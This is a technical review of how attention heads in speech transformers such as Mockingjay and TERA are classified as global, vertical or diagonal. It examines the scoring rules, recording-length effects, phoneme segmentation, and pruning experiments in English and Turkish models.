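All three maps show a clear band along the diagonal, but only the head with the narrowest band is classified as diagonal under the rule. The head with the widest band never attends more than 10 steps away, and its average distance is about 5% of the input length. It still ranks last on D, so it must be labeled global or vertical.

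One head ranks first on two of the three lists, so which of those two types it gets is undefined. The middle head ranks second on all three. The paper gives no rule for such ties, so anyone repeating the method has to invent one. The V ranks here also depend on differences of a few thousandths, which arise only because positions at the ends have fewer neighbours.

Exact ties should matter less in a large model. If the three lists were in unrelated orders, only about 1.5 heads per model would tie for their best rank, whether the model had 50 heads or 500, because each head is less likely to tie in a larger model but there are more heads. Near-ties are more common. A head that ranks 40th on one list and 42nd on another is labeled just as definitely as one that ranks 1st and 140th, so publishing the three ranks along with the label would give readers much more information.

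### Scores on a common scale

One alternative is to scale each score to a fixed range. Dividing G by its maximum, ln T, gives the normalised entropy, which is 0 when each position attends to only one place and 1 when attention is spread evenly. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* does this for image models that cut each picture into 64 patches. It also divides the average attention distance by the distance between opposite corners of the picture.

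Fixed limits can show differences between networks that ranking heads within each network would hide. The paper compares the same small network trained on one set of images in two ways, with basic methods and with three modern additions. The most local head had an average distance of 0.316 under basic training and 0.008 under modern training. Further runs traced the change to CutMix, a technique that pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another. The most local head's average distance was always 0.024 or below with CutMix and above 0.210 without it. Under ranking, the most local head would come first on D in every run, so the rule would call it diagonal at either 0.316 or 0.008.

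Dividing by ln T does not remove the effect of length, however, except at the two ends of the scale. A head that always spreads its attention evenly over three neighbours has a normalised entropy of 0.24 with 100 positions and 0.16 with 1,000. For a head that always attends evenly to half of the input, the value rises from 0.85 to 0.90.

Dividing each entropy by ln T, where T is the number of frames in the recording, can change the heads' ranks when recordings differ in length. Suppose one head has an entropy of 4.0 in both a 100-frame recording and a 1,000-frame recording, while another has 3.0 in the short one and 5.2 in the long one. The second head has flatter attention by the raw average, 4.1 against 4.0, but the first is flatter after the division, 0.72 against 0.70. Raw averages give long recordings more influence because entropies can be larger there.

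A common scale still needs a rule for choosing the label. The obvious one is to stretch each score so that it runs from 0 at its lowest possible value to 1 at its highest, and to pick the largest. Another is to use the three parts of ln T from the previous section, which measure the flatness of the rows, the unevenness of the columns and the differences between rows, and to pick the largest part. (Large differences between rows would count as diagonal, although they do not guarantee nearness.) Head d gets a different label from each method:

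| Method | Global | Vertical | Diagonal | Label for head d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rank | 3rd | 2nd | 3rd | Vertical |
| Largest score on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.62 | Diagonal |
| Largest part of ln T | 2.50 | 1.41 | 0.70 | Global |

The other five heads keep their labels under all three methods, though under the second, c is vertical by only 0.61 to 0.60. That method favours the diagonal label because even a perfectly flat head scores 0.55 on the stretched D. A long flat map similarly scores about 0.56 on the distance score in *Branchformer* (2022), a speech recognition paper. *Branchformer* divides each position's average distance by the largest distance possible from that position, then subtracts the result from 1. Equal values on two scores can mean different things even when the scores have the same limits, and the label for a head like d depends mostly on the method.

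*Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) gets comparable numbers by measuring every shape in the same unit. It keeps only the attention weights above a threshold, then computes the share of these strong links that continue in a diagonal, vertical or horizontal direction. All three scores are fractions of the same total, so they need no rescaling. (As printed, the vertical formula compares neighbouring keys for one query, which would be a horizontal run, so the indices are probably swapped.)

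These scores measure lines in the attention map, not how near the attended tokens are or how evenly attention is spread. A diagonal line 50 positions from the main diagonal would score as high as one beside it. In a causal model with a threshold of 0.1, a flat head has strong links only in its first nine rows, so its scores would be based on just that small corner of the map.

### Labels from fixed thresholds

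Thresholds can also classify the heads themselves. A head gets a label if its score passes a set value, regardless of the other heads' scores. A head that passes no threshold gets no specific label.

Hegazy, Alanwar and Elhoushi (2026), in *Gated Recurrent Transformers*, used this method on a language model that applies the same five layers six times in a row. The five layers have 100 heads:

| Label | Condition | Heads |
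|---|---|---|
| Local or sharp | Entropy below 1.0 | 2 |
| Previous-token | More than 35% of attention on the previous token | 3 |
| Self-attention | More than 35% of attention on the current token | 2 |
| Broad | Entropy above 4.0 | 7 |
| General | None of the above | 86 |

An entropy of 1.0 corresponds to attention spread evenly over fewer than three positions, and an entropy of 4.0 to about 55. The average over all heads was between 2.77 and 3.00, so a typical head falls well inside that range. The ranking rule would have given each of the 86 general heads a type. The thresholds avoid that, but they leave most of the model's heads without one.

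Some of that is due to the choice of conditions. None of them tests for columns, so a vertical head would count as sharp, broad or general depending on its entropy. The conditions also overlap. The clearest specialist, with an entropy of 0.30 and 88% of its attention on the previous token, satisfies two of them. Since the counts add up to 100, each head must have received only one label, but the paper does not state which condition takes priority. Its closing summary gives different counts, with 14 previous-token heads, 8 broad heads and 11 self-attention heads. Even with those counts, about two thirds of the heads would have no specific label.

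Absolute values revealed a change that ranks would miss. From the first pass through the layers to the fourth, the average entropy fell from 3.00 to 2.77, then rose to 2.82, while individual heads mostly kept the same kind of attention pattern. If all the heads sharpen together and stay in the same order, separate rankings for each pass show no change.

A threshold is easiest to defend when the scores fall into separate groups. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) looked for heads in a chest X-ray model that attend to the top left corner of the image instead of the lungs. It divided each head's average attention in the corner by its average attention in the centre, and classified heads with a ratio above 2 as spurious. The spurious heads had an average ratio of 57.5 and the others 0.77, and any threshold from 2 to 10 gave the same groups. Hegazy and colleagues report no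 such test for their cut-offs. If the scores of the 86 general heads form a continuum, moving the entropy limit from 4.0 to 3.5 could relabel many of them.

Patterns can also be compared within a single head. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) checked which of several known patterns explained a head's behaviour on each token, and labelled the head by the pattern that explained the most tokens. For example, a head would be labelled a bracket-matching head if matching brackets explained 30% of its tokens, two other patterns explained 20% and 10%, and 40% remained unexplained. As with ranks, the pattern that determines the label may fit the head poorly. But the percentages can be compared directly because they all count tokens, the label does not depend on other heads, and the unexplained share can be reported. In the model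 studied, the patterns explained almost all the tokens of every head by the end of training, in some cases only after further inspection by hand.

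## What the three types did in the Mockingjay speech model

Yang and colleagues sorted heads into types to find out what they do, and concluded that each type "possesses its own unique functionality". In their account, diagonal heads follow phonemes and matter most, vertical heads pick out particular sounds and help identify the speaker, and global heads matter least. The evidence comes from three versions of one speech model, Mockingjay, which has about 85 million parameters and is small by present standards.

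### Learning to fill in hidden audio

In *Mockingjay*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a transformer on speech without transcripts. The model learns to reconstruct hidden parts of a recording from the audio on both sides. The training procedure selects 15% of the frames and sets them to zero 80% of the time, replaces them with random frames 10% of the time and leaves them intact the other 10%, so that the model also trains on undamaged audio.

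Neighbouring frames sound nearly alike, so a model could fill in a single missing frame by copying the one beside it. To prevent this, the procedure hides several frames in a row. After training, the model's output vectors replace ordinary audio features as the input to a small classifier for another task. In a test with 63 speakers, this raised speaker recognition accuracy from 70.06% to 96.26%.

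Yang and colleagues used the larger of two Mockingjay designs, which has 12 layers of 12 heads (144 in total). They trained three versions of it on 360 hours of read English speech. The versions are named M3, M6 and M9 after the number of consecutive frames hidden.

At 10 milliseconds per frame, the hidden stretches last 30, 60 and 90 milliseconds. Bharadwaj, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping*, put the average speech sound at 83 milliseconds in TIMIT, a collection of English recordings with marked phoneme boundaries. M3 can therefore usually see part of the phoneme it has to complete, while M9 sometimes has to reconstruct a whole one. (The larger design also stacks three frames into one position. Neither team specifies whether the hidden stretches count frames before or after stacking, but only the first reading fits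 the remark by Yang and colleagues that three frames typically fall within one phoneme.)

### Longer gaps and shifted diagonals

M3 had the most diagonal heads, and the models with longer gaps had more global ones. Liu and colleagues introduced longer gaps to make the model rely on wider structure, so this is the expected direction. However, the counts depend on how the heads were ranked, as the previous section explained. In all three models, each type was spread fairly evenly over the layers.

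The gaps had a second effect, which is visible in the attention maps without any ranking. In every model, the bright line in sharply focused diagonal heads ran to the left or right of the main diagonal, and the shift was larger in models trained with longer gaps. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models attended to more distant frames to get useful information.

The distances within gaps support this. In a gap of three frames, the middle frame is two steps from the nearest visible audio, and in a gap of nine it is five steps away. During training, a head that attended only to its own position would get no audio from inside a gap. Such a head would add little on intact audio either, because each layer of Mockingjay has a residual connection, which keeps each position's own vector and adds the heads' output to it.

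### Finding phoneme boundaries in a diagonal map

Other diagonal heads had block-diagonal maps. When Yang and colleagues drew the true phoneme boundaries over one of these maps, the edges of the blocks seemed to match them. They tested the match with phoneme segmentation, the task of finding where one speech sound ends and the next begins. The method has three steps:

1. Treat each row of the attention map as a description of the frame that is looking.
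2. Compare every row with every other row, which gives a table of similarities.
3. Apply an existing algorithm that extracts boundaries from such a table.

In the small block-diagonal map from the first section, rows 1 and 2 are both 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 and rows 3 and 4 are both 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5. Rows 2 and 3 have weight on entirely different frames, so the boundary falls between frames 2 and 3.

The same algorithm works on any description of the frames, so different descriptions can be compared directly. As a baseline, Yang and colleagues used MFCCs, a standard compact summary of the sound spectrum in each frame. They tuned a few of the algorithm's settings on a small part of TIMIT's training recordings and scored the results on its test recordings. They counted a detected boundary as correct if it was within 20 milliseconds of a true one.

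Their measure was the R-value. Räsänen, Laine and Altosaar (2009), in *An Improved Speech Segmentation Quality Measure*, designed it because adding boundaries at random can improve the usual scores. With a 20-millisecond tolerance on each side, the zones that count as correct cover 45% of TIMIT's playing time. The R-value combines the hit rate HR, which is the percentage of true boundaries found, with the over-segmentation OS, which is the percentage of surplus boundaries:

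r₁ = √((100 − HR)² + OS²)

r₂ = (HR − OS − 100) / √2

R = 1 − (|r₁| + |r₂|) / 200

A perfect result has HR = 100 and OS = 0, which gives R = 1, or 100 on the percentage scale. If a method places the right number of boundaries but finds only 80% of the true ones, r₁ is 20, r₂ is −14.1 and R is 83%. Yang and colleagues used strict counting, in which one detected boundary cannot count as a hit for two true boundaries that are close together.

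The last column below translates each R-value into a hit rate, assuming that the method placed exactly as many boundaries as there really are:

| Rows that the algorithm compared | R-value | Equivalent hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attention map of one M3 head | 79.99 | 76.6% |
| Attention map of one M6 head | 78.43 | 74.7% |
| Attention map of one M9 head | 78.19 | 74.4% |
| MFCCs | 76.68 | 72.7% |

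On the same assumption, randomly placed boundaries would match about 36% of the true ones and score about 45. The attention maps therefore do far better than chance, but ordinary audio features already provide most of that advantage. The best head finds about four more boundaries in every hundred than MFCCs do.

Yang and colleagues picked one visibly block-diagonal head by hand from each model, so the scores describe good examples and don't show how many diagonal heads follow phonemes. They attribute the decline from M3 to M9 to the gaps. If the gaps usually leave part of a phoneme visible, the model learns to use frames from that phoneme, but if they sometimes hide all of it, the model has to use frames outside it. This is plausible, but with one head from one training run per setting, the difference of 0.24 between M6 and M9 could easily be chance.

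The test also doesn't show that the head distinguishes phonemes as such, because a head that attends to nearby frames with a similar sound would produce blocks too. Yang and colleagues found that the similarity table for MFCCs also gives high values to frames that sound alike but lie far apart, whereas the block-diagonal heads do not attend to distant frames. Some of the heads' advantage may come from this restriction to neighbours. Limiting the MFCC comparison to nearby frames would have tested that.

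Researchers can find boundaries in newer models without attention maps. Choi and colleagues examined the vectors in the final layer of WavLM at TIMIT boundaries where voicing changes, as between "s" and "z". On average, the vectors switched from one sound to the next at the annotated boundary. Bharadwaj and colleagues built a segmentation method on such vectors that needs less than a minute of labelled speech. It reached an R-value of 80.0 on TIMIT, also with strict counting and a 20-millisecond tolerance. A version of WavLM fully trained on TIMIT's labels reached 89.6. The M3 head thus performs about as well as Bharadwaj and colleagues' method and well below the fully trained model.

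### From frames to phonemes

Vertical and global maps are harder to interpret by eye. A strong column can show that every frame attends to frame 120, for example, but not which sound occurs there. Yang and colleagues therefore added up attention by phoneme, using TIMIT recordings in which every frame has one of 39 phoneme labels, including silence. This produced a phoneme relation map, with a row for each attending phoneme and a column for each phoneme attended to.

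The first step is to add up the attention between each pair of phonemes. For looking phoneme m and looked-at phoneme n,

P′[m, n] = (1/T) Σ_q Σ_k A[q, k]

where the sums include only pairs in which frame q belongs to phoneme m and frame k to phoneme n. The team averages this over all recordings.

These totals favour common sounds. Silence occurs in every recording, so even a head without preferences gives it a lot of attention. The second step corrects for this:

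P[m, n] = (P′[m, n] − P_U[m, n]) / P_U[m, n]

Here P_U is the distribution of all possible phoneme relations in the recordings. If this means each relation's share of all frame pairs, P_U is what a head would produce if it spread its attention evenly over all frames. A value of 0 then means no preference, 1 means twice as much attention as expected, and −1 means no attention.

The third step averages each column, which gives the head's concentration on phoneme n:

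C[n] = (1/|Y|) Σ_m P[m, n]

where |Y| is the number of phonemes. Yang and colleagues speak of "focus" when this number is positive and "neglect" when it is negative.

The four-position map from the first section can serve as an example. Suppose its frames are silence, "s", "a" and "a". The two "a" frames give weights of 0.6 and 0.4 to the "s" frame, so P′ for "a" looking at "s" is (0.6 + 0.4)/4 = 0.25. In a flat head it would be 0.125, since 2 of the 16 frame pairs are of this kind. P is therefore 1.0. The full map is:

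| Looking phoneme | Silence | s | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 1.8 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| s | −0.2 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| a | −0.6 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Concentration | 0.33 | 0.47 | −0.40 |

The head focuses on "s" and neglects "a". Its concentration on silence is also positive, but only because silence attends strongly to itself; the other two phonemes attend to silence less than expected. A single concentration value can therefore mask differences between the rows, so the full relation map is more reliable evidence that a head treats a phoneme the same way everywhere.

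### Focus, neglect and their link to verticality

In the relation maps, some heads' preferences depended on the phoneme of the attending frame. One, described earlier, favoured frames with the same phoneme, and another avoided them. In a third, silence attended to silence and speech to speech, and a fourth roughly reversed this. Other heads had the same preference whatever the attending phoneme. One attended to silence, another avoided it, a third attended to the hissing sounds "ch", "jh", "s" and "sh", and a fourth avoided "s" and "sh".

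Vertical heads typically had uniform preferences of the second kind. To check this connection, Yang and colleagues plotted each head's V against its most extreme concentration. Heads with high V focused strongly on particular phonemes. Among heads with lower V, even a slight increase in V was associated with more focus or more neglect.

V rises when a head either focuses on silence or neglects it, but focus raises it much more. Suppose 20 of the 100 frames in a recording are silent. A flat head, which spreads its attention evenly over all the frames, has V = −ln 100 = −4.61. A head that puts all its attention on one silent frame has V = 0 and a concentration of 4 on silence, because silence gets five times its expected share. A head that ignores the silent frames and spreads its attention evenly over the rest has V = −ln 80 = −4.38 and a concentration of −1 on silence.

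Neglect cannot go below −1, but focus has no fixed upper limit. For a sound that fills 1% of the frames, it could reach 99. A few heads had such strong focus that the team had to enlarge one corner of the plot to show the others.

That corner also contained heads with low V and extreme neglect of every phoneme. These were diagonal heads, which attend only to neighbouring frames and so give most pairs of phonemes almost no attention. Their negative scores reflect distance rather than which phonemes are involved, so any claim that a head neglects a phoneme must be checked against its D score.

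V and focus are linked partly by definition. In a single recording, a strong column must fall on some phoneme, so that phoneme will show focus. The empirical finding is that the columns fall on the same kinds of sound in different recordings. If they fell on arbitrary frames, the preferences would largely cancel out in the average.

Even so, these heads may respond to acoustic features rather than phonemes. The four hissing sounds share an acoustic quality, and silence is low volume. Position could also explain the apparent focus on silence. Recordings often begin and end with a pause, so a head that always attended to the first frame would seem to be attending to silence. Testing a head on recordings with the pauses cut off or moved would show whether it follows silence or position.

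### Switching heads off in order of their scores

The relation maps describe where heads look but not whether the model needs them. To find out, Yang and colleagues ranked all 144 heads by G and switched them off one group after another, starting with the highest scores. They did the same for V and for D, always in the finished model. At every stage they measured three things:

- how accurately the model's original output layer could reconstruct the sound spectrum,
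- how well a small classifier could name the phoneme in each frame,
- how well a classifier could name the speaker, either from a single frame or from the average over a whole recording.

The order of importance was the same in all three models, so the team shows the full comparison only for M3:

| Heads removed first | Reconstruction | Phoneme classification | Speaker recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
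| Highest D | Large loss after 24 heads | Large loss after 24 heads, then a partial recovery | Large loss after 24 heads |
| Highest V | Little loss | Improves | Falls faster than when removing by G |
| Highest G | Least effect | Improves | Least effect |

Twenty-four heads are a sixth of the model. The three orders remove equal numbers of heads, so the comparison avoids the uneven groups in the BERT test by Guan and colleagues. It is good evidence that this trained model relies more on its most local heads than on those with the flattest attention or the strongest columns.

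The recovery in the D order fits the other two results, since the heads removed after the first 24 resemble the vertical and global ones, whose removal improves phoneme classification. Yang and colleagues suspect that vertical heads bring in distant sounds regardless of the phoneme being processed, and that this blurs local detail.

A purely flat or purely vertical head sends the same vector to every position, so that vector cannot help to tell one frame's phoneme from another's. It can still carry information about the speaker, who usually stays the same throughout a recording. This may explain why vertical heads matter more for recognising speakers than for recognising phonemes.

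It would also explain why the effect of removing global heads depended on the classifier's input. Removing heads by G lowered speaker recognition from single frames in M3, M6 and M9, but the loss was much smaller when the classifier used the average over the whole recording. A flat head gives each frame something close to an average of the recording, so removing it matters less when the classifier does its own averaging.

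From these curves, Yang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the heads can be removed "without sacrificing performance". That holds for phoneme classification, which improved, and roughly for speaker recognition over whole recordings, but not for speaker recognition from single frames. Global heads also mattered less in the models trained with longer gaps, so the number of heads that can be removed depends on the model's training as well as the task.

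The conclusion also does not apply to heads labelled global, because the team removed heads in order of their raw scores and did not use the labels. If each type had a third of the heads, there would be 48 global ones, so removing 72 heads in order of G would take out at least 24 labelled vertical or diagonal. The experiment supports statements about heads with high G, V or D, which match the types only near the top of each list.

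### Ranking by largest weight

Yang and colleagues also compared G with a simpler measure of a head's importance, its maximum attention weight. The essential heads were the same under both rankings, but the heads to remove first were different. Removing heads by G harmed speaker recognition less than removing them by maximum weight.

The two rankings differed in the first 24 heads they removed. Most heads removed only by the weight ranking showed clear neglect of some phoneme. Among the heads removed only by G, the team plotted the one on which the two rankings disagreed most, and it had no recognisable pattern.

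The head from the earlier example, which ignores 20 silent frames out of 100, has a G of 4.38 and a largest weight of only 0.0125. A second head is flat in 99 rows but puts half its attention on a single frame in the remaining row. Its largest weight is 0.5, which makes it look important, but its G is 4.59. Pruning by largest weight removes the first head before the second, while pruning by G reverses that order.

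The team concludes that heads with neglect are essential for identifying speakers, perhaps because ignoring silence leaves more attention for frames that reveal the voice. The evidence is indirect, because the two groups of heads may differ in other ways. A direct test would remove only the neglecting heads and compare the loss with that from removing other heads of similar G.

### Limiting how far heads can look

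Most heads in these models spread their attention over long distances, whatever their type. To test whether distant audio is unhelpful for recognising phonemes, Yang and colleagues ran a second pruning experiment. They kept all the heads but set the attention weight between any two positions more than r steps apart to 0. They conclude that limiting the attention span, like removing some global heads, can make the model faster and its output more useful.

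This result is not fully independent of the first experiment because the method, as described, deletes distant weights without scaling up those that remain. In a recording of 1,000 positions with r = 10, a flat head keeps about 2% of its weight, a vertical head keeps its weight only at the 21 positions around its column, and a narrow diagonal head loses nothing. Limiting the span therefore nearly switches off the global and vertical heads while keeping the diagonal ones. Rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 would have turned flat heads into local averages and tested distance more directly.

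### Removing heads with retraining

In both experiments the transformer had no chance to adapt to the missing heads. Removing many heads at once gives later layers inputs unlike any in training, which may cause some of the drop in performance. The drop indicates how much the trained model relies on a group of heads, but another head might be able to learn the same function.

In *Compressing Transformer-Based Self-Supervised Models for Speech Processing*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2022) let MelHuBERT adapt as they removed heads. Like Mockingjay, this 12-layer speech model learns by filling in hidden audio, but it predicts a category for each hidden frame instead of the sound itself. They removed the heads whose output had the least influence on the training loss, trained the model for another 25,000 steps, and repeated the process. With only a third of the heads left, the model still recognised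 phonemes and speakers as well as before. The claim that more than half the heads can be removed therefore also holds for a second model, on both tasks.

As Lin and colleagues removed more heads, the remaining ones became more diagonal on average. They measured this with the same distance score as in *Branchformer*, which is 1 when every position attends only to itself. They attribute the rise to the additional training, during which less diagonal heads became more diagonal. A head's shape can therefore change after other heads are removed. They call the starting average of 0.64 high, but a flat head already scores about 0.56, so the full model was far from diagonal on average.

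These results also weaken the link between vertical heads and speakers. MelHuBERT kept its ability to identify speakers while its attention became more local. Shrinking the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, damaged that ability immediately. *Identifying Speaker Information in Feed-Forward Layers of Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (2025) follows up on this finding by testing ways to prune these layers while protecting selected neurons. Vertical heads may well carry information about the speaker in Mockingjay, but a speech model does not necessarily need them to carry it.

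Lin and colleagues then tested whether diagonal heads need attention. They replaced the most diagonal heads step by step and retrained the rest of the model each time. They first substituted a pure diagonal map, in which each position passes on only its own value. Phoneme recognition was about 2 to 3% worse than with ordinary head removal. They then substituted a convolution, a filter that combines neighbouring positions with the same weights everywhere. With a filter that reached ten frames to each side, the model did as well as with ordinary head removal.

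Wu, Hsieh and colleagues (2020) reached a similar result in *Input-independent Attention Weights Are Expressive Enough*. They sorted the attention weights of audio transformers into four general cases and initialised a model with weights based on these cases. The model performed about as well as one with ordinary attention on phoneme and speaker classification, and took 20% less time to train and run.

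A convolution could replace many diagonal heads in MelHuBERT, even though its weights do not depend on the input and so it cannot widen its reach for a long phoneme or stop at the edge of a short one. Those heads apparently helped by mixing nearby frames. The block-diagonal heads in Mockingjay do adjust to the sounds around them, but the pruning experiments removed them together with heads that attend a fixed distance to one side. The experiments therefore do not show that the steep loss after 24 heads were removed came from losing the ability to track phonemes.

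## English and Turkish speech models compared, and the effect of recording length

The Mockingjay results come from models trained only on English. Attention to nearby frames may be enough to recognise most English sounds, but some languages have sound patterns that span longer stretches of speech. Gopinath and Rodriguez therefore repeated much of the analysis with one model trained on English and one trained on Turkish.

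Both models were versions of TERA, a successor to Mockingjay that learns to reconstruct audio altered in time, frequency or magnitude. TERA is small, with three layers of 12 attention heads each and 21.3 million parameters. The Turkish model was trained on about 100 hours of Common Voice, a collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers, and the English model on LibriSpeech, which consists of audiobook recordings.

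### Why Turkish might need distant attention

Many Turkish suffixes change their vowel to match the word they attach to, a pattern called vowel harmony that English does not have. The suffix meaning "of" is "-in" after "el" (hand) but "-un" after "pul" (stamp), because its vowel must match the word's vowel in tongue position and lip rounding. An earlier vowel can help a model fill in a missing suffix vowel, so it was reasonable to guess that a Turkish model would learn more long-distance attention. Global heads, which Yang and colleagues had found the safest to remove, might then matter more in Turkish.

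The distances are short, however. In "pulun", the second "u" comes two phonemes after the first, or roughly 16 frames at about 80 milliseconds per phoneme. In a recording of 385 frames, a typical length for Turkish Common Voice, a head that always attended 16 frames back would have a D of about −0.04. Such a head would be much more diagonal than the average head in either model. Vowel harmony is therefore a better reason to expect diagonals shifted to one side than to expect global heads.

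Gopinath and Rodriguez looked for signs of harmony in phoneme relation maps, which add up the attention for each pair of phonemes. They used 200 recordings in each language and averaged the maps of the 12 heads in the last layer. In both languages, phonemes attended mostly to themselves. Turkish vowels did not attend especially to other vowels, and the maps for the two languages did not clearly differ.

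This is only weak evidence that the Turkish model ignores harmony. An average over 12 heads can hide a single head that links vowels. It also includes diagonal heads, which Yang and colleagues left out of their relation maps. The frames of a phoneme are next to each other, so any head that attends to nearby frames makes phonemes appear to attend to themselves. In "pulun", harmony links one "u" to the other, and a relation map cannot distinguish attention between the two from attention within a single "u".

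### The average scores

Gopinath and Rodriguez scored every head on 10 random recordings per language and averaged the results:

| Average over all heads | English | Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| G | 5.56 | 4.49 |
| V | −6.92 | −5.85 |
| D | −0.118 | −0.250 |

The paper concludes that the Turkish heads are on average less global, more vertical and less diagonal than the English heads. It notes that the English recordings are longer but does not adjust the scores for this.

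The following check is not in the paper but needs only its published averages. Suppose a recording becomes twice as long and a head's attention map stretches with it, so that each position becomes two and each weight splits evenly between two columns. A row with weights 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 becomes 0.05, 0.05, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. Its entropy rises by ln 2, from 1.09 to 1.78, and the entropy of the average row rises by the same amount. In general, stretching a map by a factor c raises G by ln c and lowers V by ln c, so their sum does not change.

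The published averages fit this pattern closely. G and V each differ by about 1.07 between the two models, while the mutual information −(G + V) is 1.36 in both. If one model's recordings were about 2.9 times as long as the other's, that alone would produce both differences, since ln 2.9 is about 1.07.

### How long the recordings are

The lengths of the 20 scored recordings are not published, but the average recording lengths in the two collections differ by about the right amount. According to OpenSLR's *LibriSpeech ASR corpus*, the smaller set of clean training speech contains 100 hours. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for librispeech_asr* lists 28,539 recordings in that set, so they average 12.6 seconds.

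Turkish Common Voice recordings are much shorter, averaging 3.85 seconds in Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026), which attributes the short clips to short sentences in the older texts. Sentences in the validated part average about five words. An older release, described in MFA's *Common Voice Turkish*, has 65,625 recordings totaling 66.73 hours, an average of 3.7 seconds, so the length has changed little.

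English recordings are about 3.3 times as long as Turkish ones on average. If every attention map stretched in proportion, G and V would each shift by 1.19, slightly more than the observed 1.07. A length ratio of 2.9 would produce the observed shift, and with only 10 recordings per language, that ratio would not be surprising in the actual sample.

The V scores are also consistent with the average recording lengths in the two collections. The entropy of an average row cannot exceed ln T, so a V of −6.92 implies that the English recordings typically have at least 1,012 frames, or 10.1 seconds at TERA's rate of one frame every 10 milliseconds. The Turkish minimum is 348 frames, or 3.5 seconds.

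Using those averages as the recording lengths changes how the scores compare:

| | English | Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| Frames in an average recording | 1,261 | 385 |
| G divided by ln T | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Average attention distance, share of the recording | 0.118 | 0.250 |
| Average attention distance, frames | 149 | 96 |

The raw G is 24% higher in English, but after division by the maximum entropy the gap is only about 3%. The claim that the Turkish heads are "more vertical" is equally doubtful. V is 0.22 above its minimum of −ln T in English and 0.10 above it in Turkish, so on this measure the English heads are slightly more vertical. These differences are small enough that the lengths of the sampled recordings could reverse them.

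### Distance is harder to explain

Recording length can also move D in the observed direction. A head that always attends 10 frames away has an average distance of 2.6% of a 385-frame recording but only 0.8% of a 1,261-frame one, so D is closer to 0 in the longer recording even though the head behaves the same way in both.

But this explanation requires heads whose reach stays fixed in frames, while the explanation for G and V requires maps that stretch. D hardly changes when a map stretches. When a head's reach is fixed, a longer recording lowers V but leaves G the same, so a model with both kinds of head would show a smaller shift in G than in V. The published shifts are almost identical. Recording length explains the differences in G and V well, but some of the difference in D may have another cause, such as the language, the type of recording or the training run.

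Whether English or Turkish heads attend further away on average depends on the unit of distance. The average Turkish head attends further as a share of the recording's length, but the average English head attends further in seconds (about 1.5, compared with about 1 for Turkish). Frames or seconds are more useful for studying links between sounds, because the distance between neighbouring sounds does not change when the recording gets longer.

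Cutting the English recordings to the length of the Turkish ones and scoring the English model again would directly test the effect of recording length. Running both models on the same recordings would also help separate the effect of the model from that of the audio.

### Changing only the length

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on language models in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*. They measured how the attention of the last 16 tokens in each of 100 passages changed as more of the earlier text became visible. Those 16 tokens and the 8,192 tokens nearest the end were the same at every length. In a model with ordinary attention and 345 million parameters, doubling the visible text changed the entropy by 0.709 on average, close to ln 2 (0.693).

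When the text was eight times as long, average entropy rose by 2.63, from 4.44 to 7.07. If the attention map had only stretched, entropy would have risen by 2.08. Entropy also rose from 49% to 64% of its maximum, so attention became flatter relative to the available text. The model had trained only on inputs of 8,192 tokens, and its accuracy at retrieving a single hidden item fell from 100% at that length to 1% at eight times that length. Some of the additional entropy may therefore come from the model failing on unfamiliar lengths. This is less of a concern for TERA on recordings like those it trained on.

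There is also a theoretical reason to expect the effect. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that if the scores entering the softmax stay within fixed limits, entropy must approach its maximum as the input grows, because the softmax gives every position some weight. If the highest and lowest of T scores differ by at most R, no weight can exceed e^R/T, so the entropy is at least ln T − R. With R = 4, this minimum is 1.95 for 385 positions and 3.14 for 1,261. With R = 10, the formula gives a negative number at both lengths, which sets no useful minimum, so a head with a wide enough range of scores can keep its entropy low at either length.

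Changing the attention mechanism can remove most of the effect of length on entropy. Hu and colleagues also tested a model in which each position attends to its immediate neighbourhood and a fixed number of selected text chunks. With the same position encoding, its entropy changed by only 0.20 when the text became eight times as long. The strength of the effect therefore depends on whether the number of positions that receive attention can grow.

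Some researchers correct for length before comparing entropies. Gupta and colleagues compared two datasets that gave their table model 4 and 35 positions, so the maximum entropy was about 2.6 times as high for the one with 35. They divided each head's entropy by the maximum for its dataset. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of models trained on protein sequences, does the same for sequences of different lengths. The division does not remove the effect of length for a head that always attends to the same number of positions.

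Length can also create an apparent link between entropy and distance. When Li and colleagues ranked the tokens in their mathematics study by raw entropy, high-entropy tokens seemed to attend much further back than low-entropy ones. Tokens late in a response have more text to attend to, which allows both higher entropy and longer distances. The gap in distance became much smaller when the study used only the first 512 tokens of each response. But a difference in entropy remained, even when the calculation covered a fixed set of 256 positions.

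### Counts of head types

Gopinath and Rodriguez also assigned types to the heads of each model separately, and the Turkish model had more vertical heads. A uniform shift in the scores cannot explain this difference, because it leaves every head's rank unchanged. Such a shift could still affect the comparison of averages, which uses the two models' raw scores.

Length does not affect all heads equally, however, and then it can change the order. Take one head that always spreads its attention evenly over 21 frames and another that spreads it over 5% of the recording:

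| Head | G with 385 frames | G with 1,261 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Even attention over 21 frames | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Even attention over 5% of the recording | 2.96 | 4.14 |

The head with the fixed span ranks higher on G in the short recording than in the long one. In a model with only 36 heads, a few such changes in rank could noticeably alter the number of heads of each type. The Turkish model may really have more vertical heads, but confirming this would require recordings of equal length and more than one trained model per language.

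### Pruning in both languages

The pruning experiment is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares heads within one model on one language. Gopinath and Rodriguez trained a simple classifier to identify the phoneme in each frame, then switched off heads of each type cumulatively, starting with the highest-scoring ones. For English, they used the model trained on 100 hours to match the Turkish one.

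| | English | Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with all heads | 71.5% | 49.9% |
| Accuracy with no heads | about 39% | about 44.6% |
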